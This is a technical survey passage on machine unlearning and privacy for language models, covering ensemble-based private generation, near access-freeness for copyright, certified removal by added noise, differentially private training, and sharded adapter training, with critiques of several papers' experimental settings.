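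In the main experiment, 80 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 shared a budget of ε = 8 over 1,024 tokens. PMixED used each model with probability 3% at each token, so an average of 2.4 models took part, and about 9% of tokens came from the public model alone. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 38.63 for the public model, 25.11 for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.95 for PMixED. PMixED therefore achieved about half the improvement of ordinary fine-tuning.

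The guarantee covers a whole shard, so it holds for a forget set of any size within one shard. However, ε = 8 is a weak limit on membership inference. A smaller ε brings the output closer to the public model, and so does a longer text, because the budget is divided equally among tokens. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) extends PMixED with accounting that depends on users' actual queries and uses less of the budget on easy ones.

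*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) reports much better results under a different kind of guarantee. The method creates 128 overlapping subsets of the private data, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trains an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on each subset. One subset, chosen at random, is the real one, and the method aims to hide which one it is. All 128 adapted models vote on each token, and the program adds noise to the vote of the model trained on the real subset, according to how much the models disagree. When they all agree, no noise is needed because no one can tell from the vote which subset is real.

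The information that T tokens reveal about the choice is at most bT, where b is the budget per token. With b = 2⁻³², someone guessing whether a record was in the real subset would be right at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens, compared with 50% by chance. At the same length and with the same limit on guessing accuracy, the new method kept 98% of the improvement available without privacy, compared with 1% to 3% for PMixED.

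The two guarantees aren't equivalent, though, because PMixED limits the effect of any shard in the worst case, whereas this limit on guessing depends on the subset having been chosen at random. The overlap also means that removing a record exactly later would require retraining 64 adapters, since every record is in half of the subsets, instead of the one needed with disjoint shards.

Privacy in this sense also doesn't keep particular content out of the output. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced some of their models to memorise a planted text. The ensemble emitted it at essentially the same rate whether or not the real subset's model had memorised it, so an observer could read the text but learned nothing about which subset was real.

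### Near access-freeness

Copyright holders usually care about the opposite problem. They want the model not to reproduce their work, and may not mind if someone can tell that it was in the training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a guarantee for this case, called near access-freeness. It compares a model p with a "safe" model that trained without the copyrighted work C. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

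p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

If k is small and the safe model almost never produces something very similar to the work, then p is also unlikely to do so. The definition limits only increases in probability, so it is weaker than differential privacy, which also limits decreases.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the halves. For any work, at least one of the two is then safe. They combine them by the rule

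p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the minimums over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. The minimum is never larger than either q₁ or q₂, so p is at most 1/Z(x) times the safe model, whichever of the two that is. The sum of the minimums is 1 minus the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂. Hence, with logarithms to base 2,

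k ≤ −log(1 − TV(q₁, q₂)).

Suppose two models each recite a different memorised work half the time and otherwise write the same ordinary text. The minimum of their probabilities is zero for each work, because one of the models never produces it. The combined model therefore writes only the ordinary text. The bound allows k = 1, which means any output's probability can at most double.

Replacing the minimum with √(q₁q₂) gives logit averaging for two models. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound for this too, but it limits the average log-ratio between p and the safe model rather than the maximum. Like the bound for the minimum, it depends on how much the two models disagree on a given prompt. It becomes infinite when the models have no outputs in common, which is consistent with logit averaging having no fixed limit.

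Vyas and colleagues tested both rules token by token on language models trained on halves of a web dataset. With 350 million parameters, the loss was 3.16 for the minimum rule and 3.13 for logit averaging, slightly better than 3.2 for the separate models. The bound for the minimum rule averaged 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. If these averages held everywhere, a 100-token passage could become about 2²³ times as likely as under the safe model, but the safe model would produce it with a probability of only about 2⁻³²². They call this a crude interpretation. The averages are least likely to hold for memorised passages.

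If a work appears in m records, the construction needs m + 1 shards, so that at least one shard contains no copy. The operator also has to find every copy, including reworded ones.

Near access-freeness alone removes nothing, because q₁ and q₂ can both still contain every work they trained on. But if a work has to be deleted from one half of the data, the operator can still use the model trained on the other half, which was not trained on that work.

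### Objections to near access-freeness

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that the minimum rule can reproduce a training work word for word when a user describes only its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The proof uses an artificial training method that stores works in a lookup table indexed by their ideas, but a simple example shows how the rule can reproduce memorised text. Suppose q₁ has memorised a line and gives its next token a probability of 100%, while q₂ gives that token 1%. The minimum is 1% for the memorised token and zero for all others, so dividing by Z(x), which is also 1%, raises the memorised token to 100%.

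The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds in this case, but the bound, k, grows to log 100, or about 6.6 bits for one token. The guarantee becomes weak on prompts where one model has memorised something and gives almost no probability to alternatives. An operator could calculate k for each prompt and refuse to answer when it is too high, but would then need to set a single limit on k for all prompts.

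Cohen shows that even such a fixed limit fails over many queries. A model can satisfy the definition for any k above zero and still reveal up to k bits of its training data with each answer. Cohen constructs a model that is close to a "safe" model producing fair coin flips, but from which a user can recover the entire dataset with probability above 99%. For small k, the model encodes each bit of the data as a slight bias in its coin flips, and the user repeats each query until the bias is clear.

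These models are contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. But an attack on image generators called VA3, which Cohen reviews, provides some experimental evidence against it. The attack targeted a related method that draws samples from a model trained on all the data and rejects those that are too unlikely under the safe models. Repeated queries with a picture's original caption raised the chance of getting an infringing copy from 0.40% to 13.64%. With prompts optimised for the attack, the chance rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. Cohen considers this strong evidence of a weakness, but notes that the attackers' version fixed the share of samples to accept instead of fixing k, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

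Lawyers have raised other objections. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would have copied it from somewhere else anyway. Cohen agrees that the comparison with a safe model is no legal defence, and that any protection comes from making similar outputs rare. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, because privacy-based definitions restrict lawful uses of a work and also miss expression repeated across many works. Cohen accepts both points but says they attack a straw man, since neither Cohen nor Vyas and colleagues propose to replace copyright law with a formula.

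Cohen's alternative protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. Differentially private training provides this protection when no copyrighted expression appears in more than one training record. But the bound on the risk of copying grows in proportion to the number of copyrighted works in the data, so Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest. Checking that no expression repeats might be feasible for tens of thousands of fine-tuning records, but Cohen calls it hopeless for the data behind a large pretrained model.

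### What the guarantees cover and cost

| Method | What it bounds | For how many queries | Models run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | Effect of dropping one of n members: at most 1/n per token | Adds up to L/n over L tokens | n |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Number of added or deleted records that can't change an answer | Any number, but only for answers with a large enough lead | n |
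| SubMix | Effect of one part of the data on all answers, under a relaxed definition | Until the budget runs out | Two per part, plus the public model |
| PMixED | Effect of one shard on all answers | A number fixed in advance, 1,024 tokens in the main test | About 3.4 on average in the main test |
| PAC-private generation | Information about which subset is real | Grows with each token, but very slowly | 128, plus the public model |
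| Minimum rule | How much likelier an output is than under a safe model | One at a time | 2, or m + 1 if a work appears in m records |

Running many models for every token can take more compute than the retraining it avoids. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many queries a system can answer per deletion before the extra compute for answering them exceeds the compute saved on retraining. The same calculation can be applied to an ensemble of 20 full-sized models that split 100 million training tokens equally. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as running the model on it. Retraining a single model on all 100 million tokens therefore takes about as much compute as generating 300 million tokens, while retraining one ensemble member on its 5 million takes about as much as generating 15 million. The ensemble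 saves the equivalent of 285 million generated tokens per deletion, but needs 19 extra model runs for every token it generates. It uses less compute overall only if users request fewer than about 15 million tokens between deletions.

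## Statistical certificates from added noise

An operator has to plan for an ensemble before training begins. A company that has already trained one ordinary model on all its data can instead move the weights close to where retraining would have put them, then add random noise to hide the difference that remains. If it can prove a limit on that difference, it can calculate how much noise an (ε, δ) certificate requires.

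### Newton steps in convex models

Certified removal, a 2020 method, applies a version of this idea to linear classifiers such as logistic regression, but the operator has to add the randomness during the original training. These classifiers have a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, and training finds its lowest point. Deleting a record changes the bowl slightly and moves that point.

A Newton step estimates where the lowest point has moved. At the trained weights w, the gradients of all the records sum to zero. Without the forgotten records, the gradients of the n retained records sum to the opposite of what the forgotten ones contributed. The step corrects for this:

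w_new = w + (1/n) · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇f(w, z),

where the sum runs over the forgotten records z, and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the retained data curves in each direction. If the loss is exactly quadratic, as in least-squares regression, the step lands on the retrained weights. In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses by a little.

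*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) gives bounds for a closely related method. The distance to the retrained weights is at most mL/(nλ) before the step and m²L²M/(2n²λ³) after it. Here m is the number of forgotten records, n is the number of retained records, L limits the size of one record's gradient, M limits how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the smallest curvature in any direction. With n = 100,000, m = L = M = 1 and λ = 0.01, the step reduces the bound from 0.001 to 0.00005.

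Noise then hides the rest. Certified removal puts it into the training loss, as a random linear term that tilts the bowl slightly. The method that Heinzler and colleagues analyse instead adds it to the weights after the step. Suppose two sets of weights are at most Δ apart, and the operator adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. A standard result gives a certificate if

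σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

which is about 4.8 Δ for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In the example, that is 0.00024 per weight, a twentieth of what the operator would need without the Newton step.

This formula doesn't contain the number of weights, because the noise only has to hide a gap along the line between the two models. But the operator doesn't know which line that is, so they have to add noise in every direction. With d weights, the noise vector has a length, or norm, of about σ√d. A classifier with a few hundred weights can usually tolerate this, but for a billion weights the norm is about 31,600σ.

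### Why the proof fails for deep networks

The proof requires λ to be positive, and the bound after the Newton step grows with 1/λ³. If λ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 in the example above, the bound becomes 50, which is far worse than the bound of 0.1 that holds without the step.

In a deep network, λ is typically zero or negative, since the loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. The loss also has many low points, so two training runs on the same data can end with very different weights. The Newton formula assumes that the gradients sum to zero, but engineers usually stop training before they do. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries.

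Researchers have extended certificates to some non-convex losses, but *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) points out that the earlier methods all assume a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes at a limited rate. Most also require a known value for that limit to set the noise. In one method, Rewind-to-Delete, the noise grows exponentially with the limit. Common networks use activation functions with sharp corners, which break the smoothness assumption, and the limit is hard to calculate for a large network.

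A common workaround is to freeze a network trained on public data and certify removal only from a simple classifier on top. The guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train the frozen network, as with SISA on a pretrained base.

### The certifying algorithm

Certified removal compares its result with retraining by the original algorithm. Later definitions allow other references. Under these, a removal procedure qualifies if its output and the output of some "certifying algorithm" that uses only the retain set satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality.

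Koloskova and colleagues mainly compare the unlearned model with a reference model that is retrained on the retain set and then put through the removal procedure with nothing to remove. Both models therefore go through the same clipping and noise. The certificate still limits the influence of the forget set, because the forget set was never used to produce the reference model.

However, the reference can be a very poor model. A procedure that replaces every weight with zero gets a perfect certificate under this definition, with ε = δ = 0, because it would turn a retrained model into the same zeros. It would fail the older definition, since ordinary retraining doesn't produce a model full of zeros. A certificate of the newer kind therefore needs separate evidence that the model still works. The certificate also doesn't show whether a skill that the model learned partly from deleted data is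 as strong as ordinary retraining would have left it.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues do not need to assume convexity or smoothness, because they limit everything that could make two models differ. Their main method has three stages.

1. Clip the trained model. If the norm of all its weights together exceeds C₀, multiply every weight by the same factor to bring the norm down to C₀.
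2. Take T training steps on the retain set. At each step, clip the gradient to norm C₁, multiply it by the learning rate γ, subtract the result from the weights, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
3. Fine-tune normally on the retain set for as long as desired.

The third stage can't weaken the certificate, because it uses none of the forgotten data. The original training can use any algorithm, but the second stage has to use plain gradient descent, without the memory of earlier gradients that optimisers such as AdamW keep.

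Suppose the procedure runs twice with the same batches, starting once from the original model and once from a retrained one. After the initial clipping, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. Each clipped gradient step can move them apart by at most another 2γC₁, whatever the loss function, so over T steps the noise must hide a total gap of 2(C₀ + C₁γT). The proof accounts for an equal part of this gap at each step, so no single step needs enough noise to hide all of it.

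Their Theorem 4.1 states the result. Without weight decay (a term that shrinks the weights at every step), and for ε below 3 ln(1/δ), the procedure has an (ε, δ) certificate if

σ² = (9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T)) · (C₀ + C₁γT)².

With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, C₀ = 10, C₁ = 1, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, C₁γT is 10, the squared bracket is 400, and 9 ln(1/δ) is about 103.6. This gives σ² ≈ 41.4 and σ ≈ 6.4. For a model with a billion weights, the noise at each step has a norm of about 6.4 × 31,600, or roughly 200,000, while the model has been clipped to norm 10.

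The appendix has a more careful calculation, which the paper recommends using in practice. By that calculation, σ of about 5.1 is enough here. The table compares both figures with the one for output perturbation, the simplest alternative, which clips the model and adds all the noise at once.

| Method | Steps | σ per step | Norm of one step's noise, for a billion weights | Norm of all the noise added |
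|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | 1 | 97 | 3.1 million | 3.1 million |
| Noisy fine-tuning, Theorem 4.1 | 1,000 | 6.4 | 204,000 | 6.4 million |
| Noisy fine-tuning, careful calculation | 1,000 | 5.1 | 161,000 | 5.1 million |

Noisy fine-tuning adds less noise at each step, but the noise accumulates. The gradient steps could in principle repair some of the damage, but in this example each can move the model by at most 0.01, or 10 over the whole run, while the accumulated noise is in the millions.

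Changing the settings doesn't help much. T = 1,000 already minimises σ given the other settings. Reducing each step's noise to the size of the model would take about 400 billion steps with correspondingly smaller gradient moves, and the noise would still add up to as much as before. Clipping the model to a smaller norm shrinks the noise and the model by the same proportion. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be hard to scale to models with very many parameters.

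With weight decay, the influence of the starting model fades exponentially, and so does the noise from earlier steps. But the simplified theorem for this case requires γλ to exceed one half, where λ is now the weight decay strength. Each step then removes more than half of every weight, so after ten steps less than a thousandth of each original weight is left.

A second variant clips the whole model to norm C₂ after every step, before adding the noise. Each step multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1. With σ = C₂ and ε = 1, that factor is about 0.51, so 18 steps are enough for δ = 10⁻⁵. At this setting, the noise on each weight is as large as the norm of the entire clipped model.

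### Experiments with noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on a network of about 4,000 weights for MNIST and one of about 20,000 for CIFAR-10. They removed a random tenth of the training data, aiming for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noisy phase always took fewer than 100 steps, and ordinary fine-tuning followed. The table shows how many passes over the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

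| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Noisy fine-tuning with clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning needed 44% fewer passes than retraining to reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 23% fewer to reach 50%, which is still low for that dataset. Another experiment put a small trainable network on top of a frozen ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on public data. With this setup, noisy fine-tuning reached 85% on CIFAR-10 about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining.

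However, the noise levels in the paper's appendix are too low for the stated certificate. Several MNIST runs clipped the model to norm 0.01 and then took one noisy step, in which the gradient could move the weights by at most 0.01. Two starting models could therefore end up almost 0.04 apart before the noise was added. Theorem 4.1 requires σ of about 0.2 in this case, and even an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives a minimum of 0.15, but the appendix lists 0.028. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this and the other gradient-clipping settings listed for ε = 1 actually give ε of about 6.6.

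The theorem is unaffected, but the experiments don't show how well the method works at ε = 1. The comparison with output perturbation is also uneven, because output perturbation received the full amount of noise, 0.097, for a model clipped to the same norm of 0.01.

### Adding noise to one block at a time

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% once the noisy phase began and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

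They prove that, within this method of proof, the noise level σ can't go below a certain value however many steps the operator takes. A better proof might allow less noise, so this limit applies to the current analysis and not to certified removal in general.

Their remedy divides the weights into k blocks of about equal size. The blocks can also be groups of directions in weight space, as in the main experiments. The program runs noisy fine-tuning on the first block while keeping the others fixed, then moves to the second, and so on. Finally, it fine-tunes the whole model normally. Every weight still receives noise, because a permanently frozen block would keep any trace of the forgotten data.

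With k blocks, each gets 1/k of the privacy budget, which would normally require more noise. But each block also has a smaller norm than the whole model, so the clipping limits can shrink by a factor of √k. These effects cancel, so the noise per weight stays the same, and the norm of the noise at each step falls by a factor of √k. In the billion-weight example, four blocks would reduce that norm from 200,000 to 100,000. Reducing it to 10, the norm of the clipped model, would take 400 million blocks of two or three weights each.

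Dolgova and Stich's second change probably matters more. They drop the initial clipping and estimate the actual distance between the original and retrained models. Noisy fine-tuning instead uses 2C₀, the largest distance that clipping allows. The actual distance may be much smaller in practice, especially if both training runs start from the same weights and use the data in the same order.

The estimate came from ten pairs of models. In each pair, one model trained on all the data, and the other trained on data in which retained examples replaced a random tenth or one class. The distance used for ViT-Tiny was 0.25 for random deletions and 0.5 for deleting a class. For ResNet-18, it was 50.

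The certificate is only as reliable as this estimate. If ten pairs all stay below some distance, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of future pairs will exceed it. The probability of exceeding it adds to δ, so ten pairs are too few to support a δ of 10⁻⁵. Dolgova and Stich describe their certificate as conditional on the distance, and say that it needs a new estimate when the kind of deletion changes. If an operator later finds that the estimate was too low, they can recalculate ε without repeating the run. Ten pairs also require twenty training runs in advance, so the method saves computation only if many similar deletion requests follow.

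The block-wise method improved accuracy. At ε = 50 with four blocks, ViT-Tiny's accuracy fell to about 42% during the noisy phase, then recovered to 89.9%. When one digit class was deleted from MNIST at ε = 75, the method reached 88.1% test accuracy, compared with 14.2% for noisy fine-tuning with the same distance estimate and 89.3% for retraining. When each CIFAR-10 class was deleted in turn, ResNet-18 averaged 83.8% accuracy after 0.8 minutes of work, compared with 85.3% after 44 minutes of retraining.

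But the values of ε in these experiments are 30 or more, and the listed setting for ResNet-18 is ε = 165,000. Even at ε = 30, e^ε is about 10¹³, so the certificate puts no useful limit on membership inference. Under the paper's own conversion formula, reducing ε to 1 would take about 21 times as much noise per weight starting from 30, and about 2,800 times as much starting from 165,000. The experiments therefore show that block-wise noise can preserve accuracy, but not that it can do so with a meaningful certificate.

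### Can certified removal be both accurate and fast?

Dolgova and Stich also argue that some certificates are too strong to be useful. The proof for noisy fine-tuning doesn't rely on the starting model being well trained, and it works for any two starting points, including a network with random weights.

Suppose that noisy fine-tuning, followed by normal fine-tuning, turns the original model into an accurate one in T steps, and that T is much smaller than the number of steps needed for retraining. Call a run a failure if its accuracy ends up below some target. Applying the certificate to the random network gives

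Pr[failure from random weights] ≤ e^ε · Pr[failure from the trained model] + δ.

With ε = 1, if 1% of runs from the trained model fail, then at most about 2.7% of runs from random weights fail. The same T steps can therefore train an accurate model from scratch on the retain set alone. This contradicts the assumption that retraining needs many more than T steps.

The argument also applies to any other starting model that never saw the forget set. If a company has a base model from before the disputed data arrived, removal with this kind of certificate can't be much faster than the best way of training onwards from that base.

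One of its several limits is that it only works when ε is small. With a 1% failure rate, the bound is 20% at ε = 3 and passes 100% at about ε = 4.6, beyond which it rules nothing out. The experiments with ε of 30 and above are well outside its range. But certificates that weak are hardly worth having, so a large ε is not a very useful way to avoid the bound.

Dolgova and Stich also concede that the contradiction assumes training to a target with 97% reliability takes about as long as training with 99% reliability, which may not hold for every model. They assume the number of steps is fixed in advance, so the argument doesn't cover a procedure that inspects the weights and decides when to stop. They call the result a structural tension rather than a strict impossibility.

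The comparison is also with the best possible retraining, while experiments use a particular training recipe. Koloskova and colleagues' method reached 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 10 passes, while their retraining took 18. If their certificate held at ε = 1 and the method missed this target in 5% of runs, the same method started from random weights would miss it in at most 14% of runs. It would then be a better way to train from scratch than the retraining they used, and little of the saving would come from the original model.

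The inequality is too weak to prove this at the noise levels Koloskova and colleagues list, but the settings of one run they plot suggest it is true. Weight decay halved the weights at each of 30 steps, leaving less than a billionth of their original values. The clipped gradients could contribute at most 0.2 to the norm of the final weights, while the noise had a norm of about 41. Koloskova and colleagues interpret the quick recovery afterwards as a sign that some of the earlier training survived, but it is hard to see where in the weights it could have been. The noise on each weight was about 0.29, close to the usual size of random starting weights in such a small network, so the noisy phase may have just produced a good starting point for new training. Running the same procedure from random weights would test this.

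The argument does not apply to methods that use some fact about the starting point. A Newton step relies on starting at the lowest point of the loss, SISA reuses checkpoints trained without the deleted record, and the block-wise method relies on the estimated distance to a retrained model. For deep networks, the hard part is proving such a fact.

### Noise calibrated to the retained data

Many certified methods take their noise levels from differential privacy, which has to hide a record in every possible dataset. They calibrate noise to the global sensitivity, the largest change in output that adding or removing the records could cause for any dataset. Heinzler and colleagues show that removal needs less noise, because its certificate compares two models that share the same retain set, so only changes around that set matter.

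They define the retain sensitivity of a procedure f at a retain set R as

RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖,

where the maximum is over all sets Z of at most m additional records. Substituting RS(R) for Δ in the noise formula above gives an (ε, δ) certificate.

Suppose an organisation publishes the median of some numbers between 0 and 1,000, and the retained numbers are 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52. One extra record could have moved the median from 50 to 49.5 or 50.5 at most, so the retain sensitivity is 0.5. If the five numbers were instead 0, 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000, one extra record could move the median from 0 to 500. Differential privacy has to allow for that dataset too, so it requires a thousand times as much noise as the retain sensitivity does.

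A removal procedure can adjust its noise to the data in this way because it and its reference both use R and add the same amount of noise. Differential privacy doesn't allow this, because the amount of noise would reveal something about the data. Even in removal, the operator must not calibrate the noise to the records that were actually deleted, because the reference is computed without them and the noise level would reveal something about them.

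For convex models, the gain comes from curvature. Engineers often add a small penalty on large weights, which guarantees a minimum curvature λ for every dataset. The loss on the retained data may have a much larger curvature, λ_R. The noise needed is then multiplied by λ/λ_R without an update and by (λ/λ_R)³ after a Newton step. If λ_R is ten times λ, the noise needed after a Newton step falls to a thousandth.

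Heinzler and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on MNIST, after compressing the images to between 15 and 50 numbers each. When the penalty was small, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance with noise based on global sensitivity, and close to that of a retrained model with noise based on retain sensitivity.

Nobody has shown how to apply this to a deep network. The curvature bounds need a convex loss, and the general definition needs the worst case over every set of records that could have been added. Dolgova and Stich's ten paired runs sample typical deletions, so they can't establish that worst case. Heinzler and colleagues also don't settle how to compute retain sensitivity efficiently, even for simpler models. Because the noise depends on the retained records, it hides what the operator deleted but doesn't necessarily protect the people whose data remains.

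### Training with differential privacy from the start

An operator can also add the noise during the original training, before anyone asks for a deletion. The usual method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch, clips each one to a maximum norm, sums them and adds Gaussian noise. This keeps any one record from having much effect on the model.

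If the whole training run is (ε, δ)-private for one record, the finished model has an (ε, δ) certificate for deleting any single record, and the operator doesn't have to do anything when a request arrives. The reference is the same training run without the record, so the certificate doesn't need a separate certifying algorithm. As Heinzler and colleagues note, there is also no second model to release, so nobody can infer what the deleted record contained by comparing the versions before and after a deletion.

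The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records, because ε grows to kε for k records and δ grows even faster, to k·e^(kε)·δ. To get ε = 1 for a forget set of 1,000 records, the operator would need ε = 0.001 for each record, which takes roughly a thousand times as much noise as ε = 1 for a single record. The noise in noisy fine-tuning doesn't depend on the number of forgotten records, because its proof covers the worst-case starting model.

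Koloskova and colleagues compared DP-SGD with noisy fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, again training a small network on top of a frozen one. They gave DP-SGD a far easier task, with a weak guarantee of ε = 50 for a forget set of 0.5% of the data instead of 10%. Even after further fine-tuning on the retained data, the DP-SGD model did not exceed 20% accuracy within 50 passes, while noisy fine-tuning reached 60% in 32.

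Retain sensitivity can sometimes improve the group bound. Suppose a model has ordinary Gaussian noise calibrated for removing one record. If the retain sensitivity for m records is at most a fraction C of the global sensitivity, then the ε for removing m records is at most mC times the original ε. With C = 0.1, the ε for removing ten records is at most the original ε for removing one. This again requires a bound on retain sensitivity, which deep networks lack.

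Google pretrained VaultGemma, an open model from 2025 with one billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. At ε = 2, a tester who accepts 1% false positives can identify at most about 7% of the sequences that were in the data. This guarantee covers a short document that appears once. For a long article that fills ten sequences, the group bound gives ε = 20, which is too weak to limit any realistic test, and a book fills a hundred sequences or more. Copies of the same text elsewhere in the data also count towards the group. Google judged the model to be about as capable as non-private models from about five years earlier.

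Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, try to recover the lost quality by using differential privacy for only part of the training. They train a base model with differential privacy and save it, then fine-tune a copy on the same data without that protection and release the copy. When a deletion request arrives, they discard the released model and fine-tune the saved base on the retained data. The deleted records can influence the new model only through the private base, so the base's guarantee also holds for the new model.

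They tested this on two pretrained language models, Phi-1.5B and Llama2-7B, using TOFU's 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. Fine-tuning from the saved base took five passes for Phi and three for Llama2, half as many as training the original pretrained model on the retained data. They report that the results were close to those of retraining. DP-SGD was too computationally demanding for them to run on Llama2, so they tried it only on Phi.

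It isn't clear how much the private base contributed to this saving. Al Mahmud and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phi scored 0.45 before training on the TOFU data and 0.42 as a private base model. Llama2 scored 0.35 and 0.38. The private bases seem to have learned very little about the invented authors. With DP-SGD, the results were nearly identical for every ε from 0.5 to 100. Anyone using this method should check whether five passes from the original Phi model would do as well. That model never saw the TOFU data, so starting from it makes removal exact.

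The certificate is also weaker than it looks. The proof correctly assumes that later training can't weaken a privacy guarantee, but it doesn't adjust ε for the size of the forget set. A forget set of 5% of TOFU has 200 question-answer pairs, so if ε is 1 for each pair, the group bound is ε = 200.

The Llama2 experiments used a different form of protection, which rewrites the training text. It replaces revealing words, mostly noun phrases, with similar words chosen at random, and a smaller ε makes the choice more random. The privacy loss adds up over the replacements, so a document with 50 of them at ε = 1 each has a total ε of 50. Unreplaced words have no protection, and the rewritten document is still in the training data. This method can make it hard to recover a name from the model, but it doesn't limit the difference between a model trained with the document and one trained without it,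 which a certificate of removal must do.

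## Partitioned training tested on language models

The noise that a meaningful certificate requires would overwhelm a large language model. Partitioning needs no noise, and researchers have tried it on several real language models, though they have nearly always partitioned only the fine-tuning data.

### Early tests on text classifiers

Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022), in *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, applied SISA to BERT-base, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. They took 60,000 examples from each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They kept a fifth of the examples for testing, split the rest into five shards, and trained a model on each shard. The five models then voted on the answer. Saving a full copy of BERT after every slice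 would take too much storage, so they froze BERT and trained only adapters, which have 1% to 5% as many weights.

Partitioned training reduced accuracy from 93% to 92% on sentiment, from 82% to 80% on duplicate questions and from 75% to 70% on the sentence task, compared with one model trained on all the data. Retraining after a deletion took about 146 seconds, versus 1,580 to 1,868 seconds for the single model.

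That is 11 to 13 times faster, although the abstract gives 100. That figure probably comes from a missing decimal point, since one entry in the results is 9748% where the times beside it give 974.8%. Partitioning can't explain even a factor of 11, because with five shards, SISA's retraining formula allows a speed-up of at most 7.5 for a single request and only about 1.2 for a batch of 16 random requests, the default in these experiments. The extra speed may come from the shard models making fewer passes over their data than the single model did.

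Partitioned training can be applied to models that generate text by combining the separately trained models' predictions at every token. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues thought the need to combine labels ruled this out.

### Switching off adapter layers

After a deletion, a SISA operator must either retrain the affected model or go back to an older checkpoint. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S3T (sequence-aware sharded sliced training), which is designed to postpone the retraining. S3T uses LoRA, an adapter that adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. Setting one of the two thin matrices to zero switches the adapter off.

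For a model with 32 layers and a shard with four slices, training goes as follows.

1. Train the adapters in the top eight layers, those nearest the output, on slice 1. All other adapters stay off.
2. Freeze these adapters and train those in the next eight layers down on slices 1 and 2.
3. Continue downwards in the same way, until the adapters in the bottom eight layers have trained on all four slices.

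If someone deletes a record from slice 3, the operator switches off the adapters in the bottom sixteen layers. This returns the model exactly to its state after stage 2, before training on slice 3, without retraining or loading another checkpoint. However, the model also loses what it learned from slice 4 and from the other records in slice 3, so it matches a model trained on only part of the retain set.

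A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every adapter, so S3T trains several copies on different orders of the slices, such as 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 copy keeps what it learned from slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion is from slice 2, the 3-4-1-2 copy still has slices 3 and 4. After two random deletions from one shard, these four orders leave a model trained on at least two slices 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a single order. By the paper's estimate, each copy takes about 0.6 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, so four copies take about 2.5 times as much.

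Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also calculate how many random deletions the system can handle before it has no usable model left. With five shards of four slices each, it can handle about 72 deletions with four slice orders and 46 with one. Using more than four orders doesn't raise this number, because only four slices can come first. But the figure of 72 counts deletions until every slice of every shard has been hit. Just before that point, the system relies on a twentieth of its fine-tuning data, and most operators would have retrained long before then.

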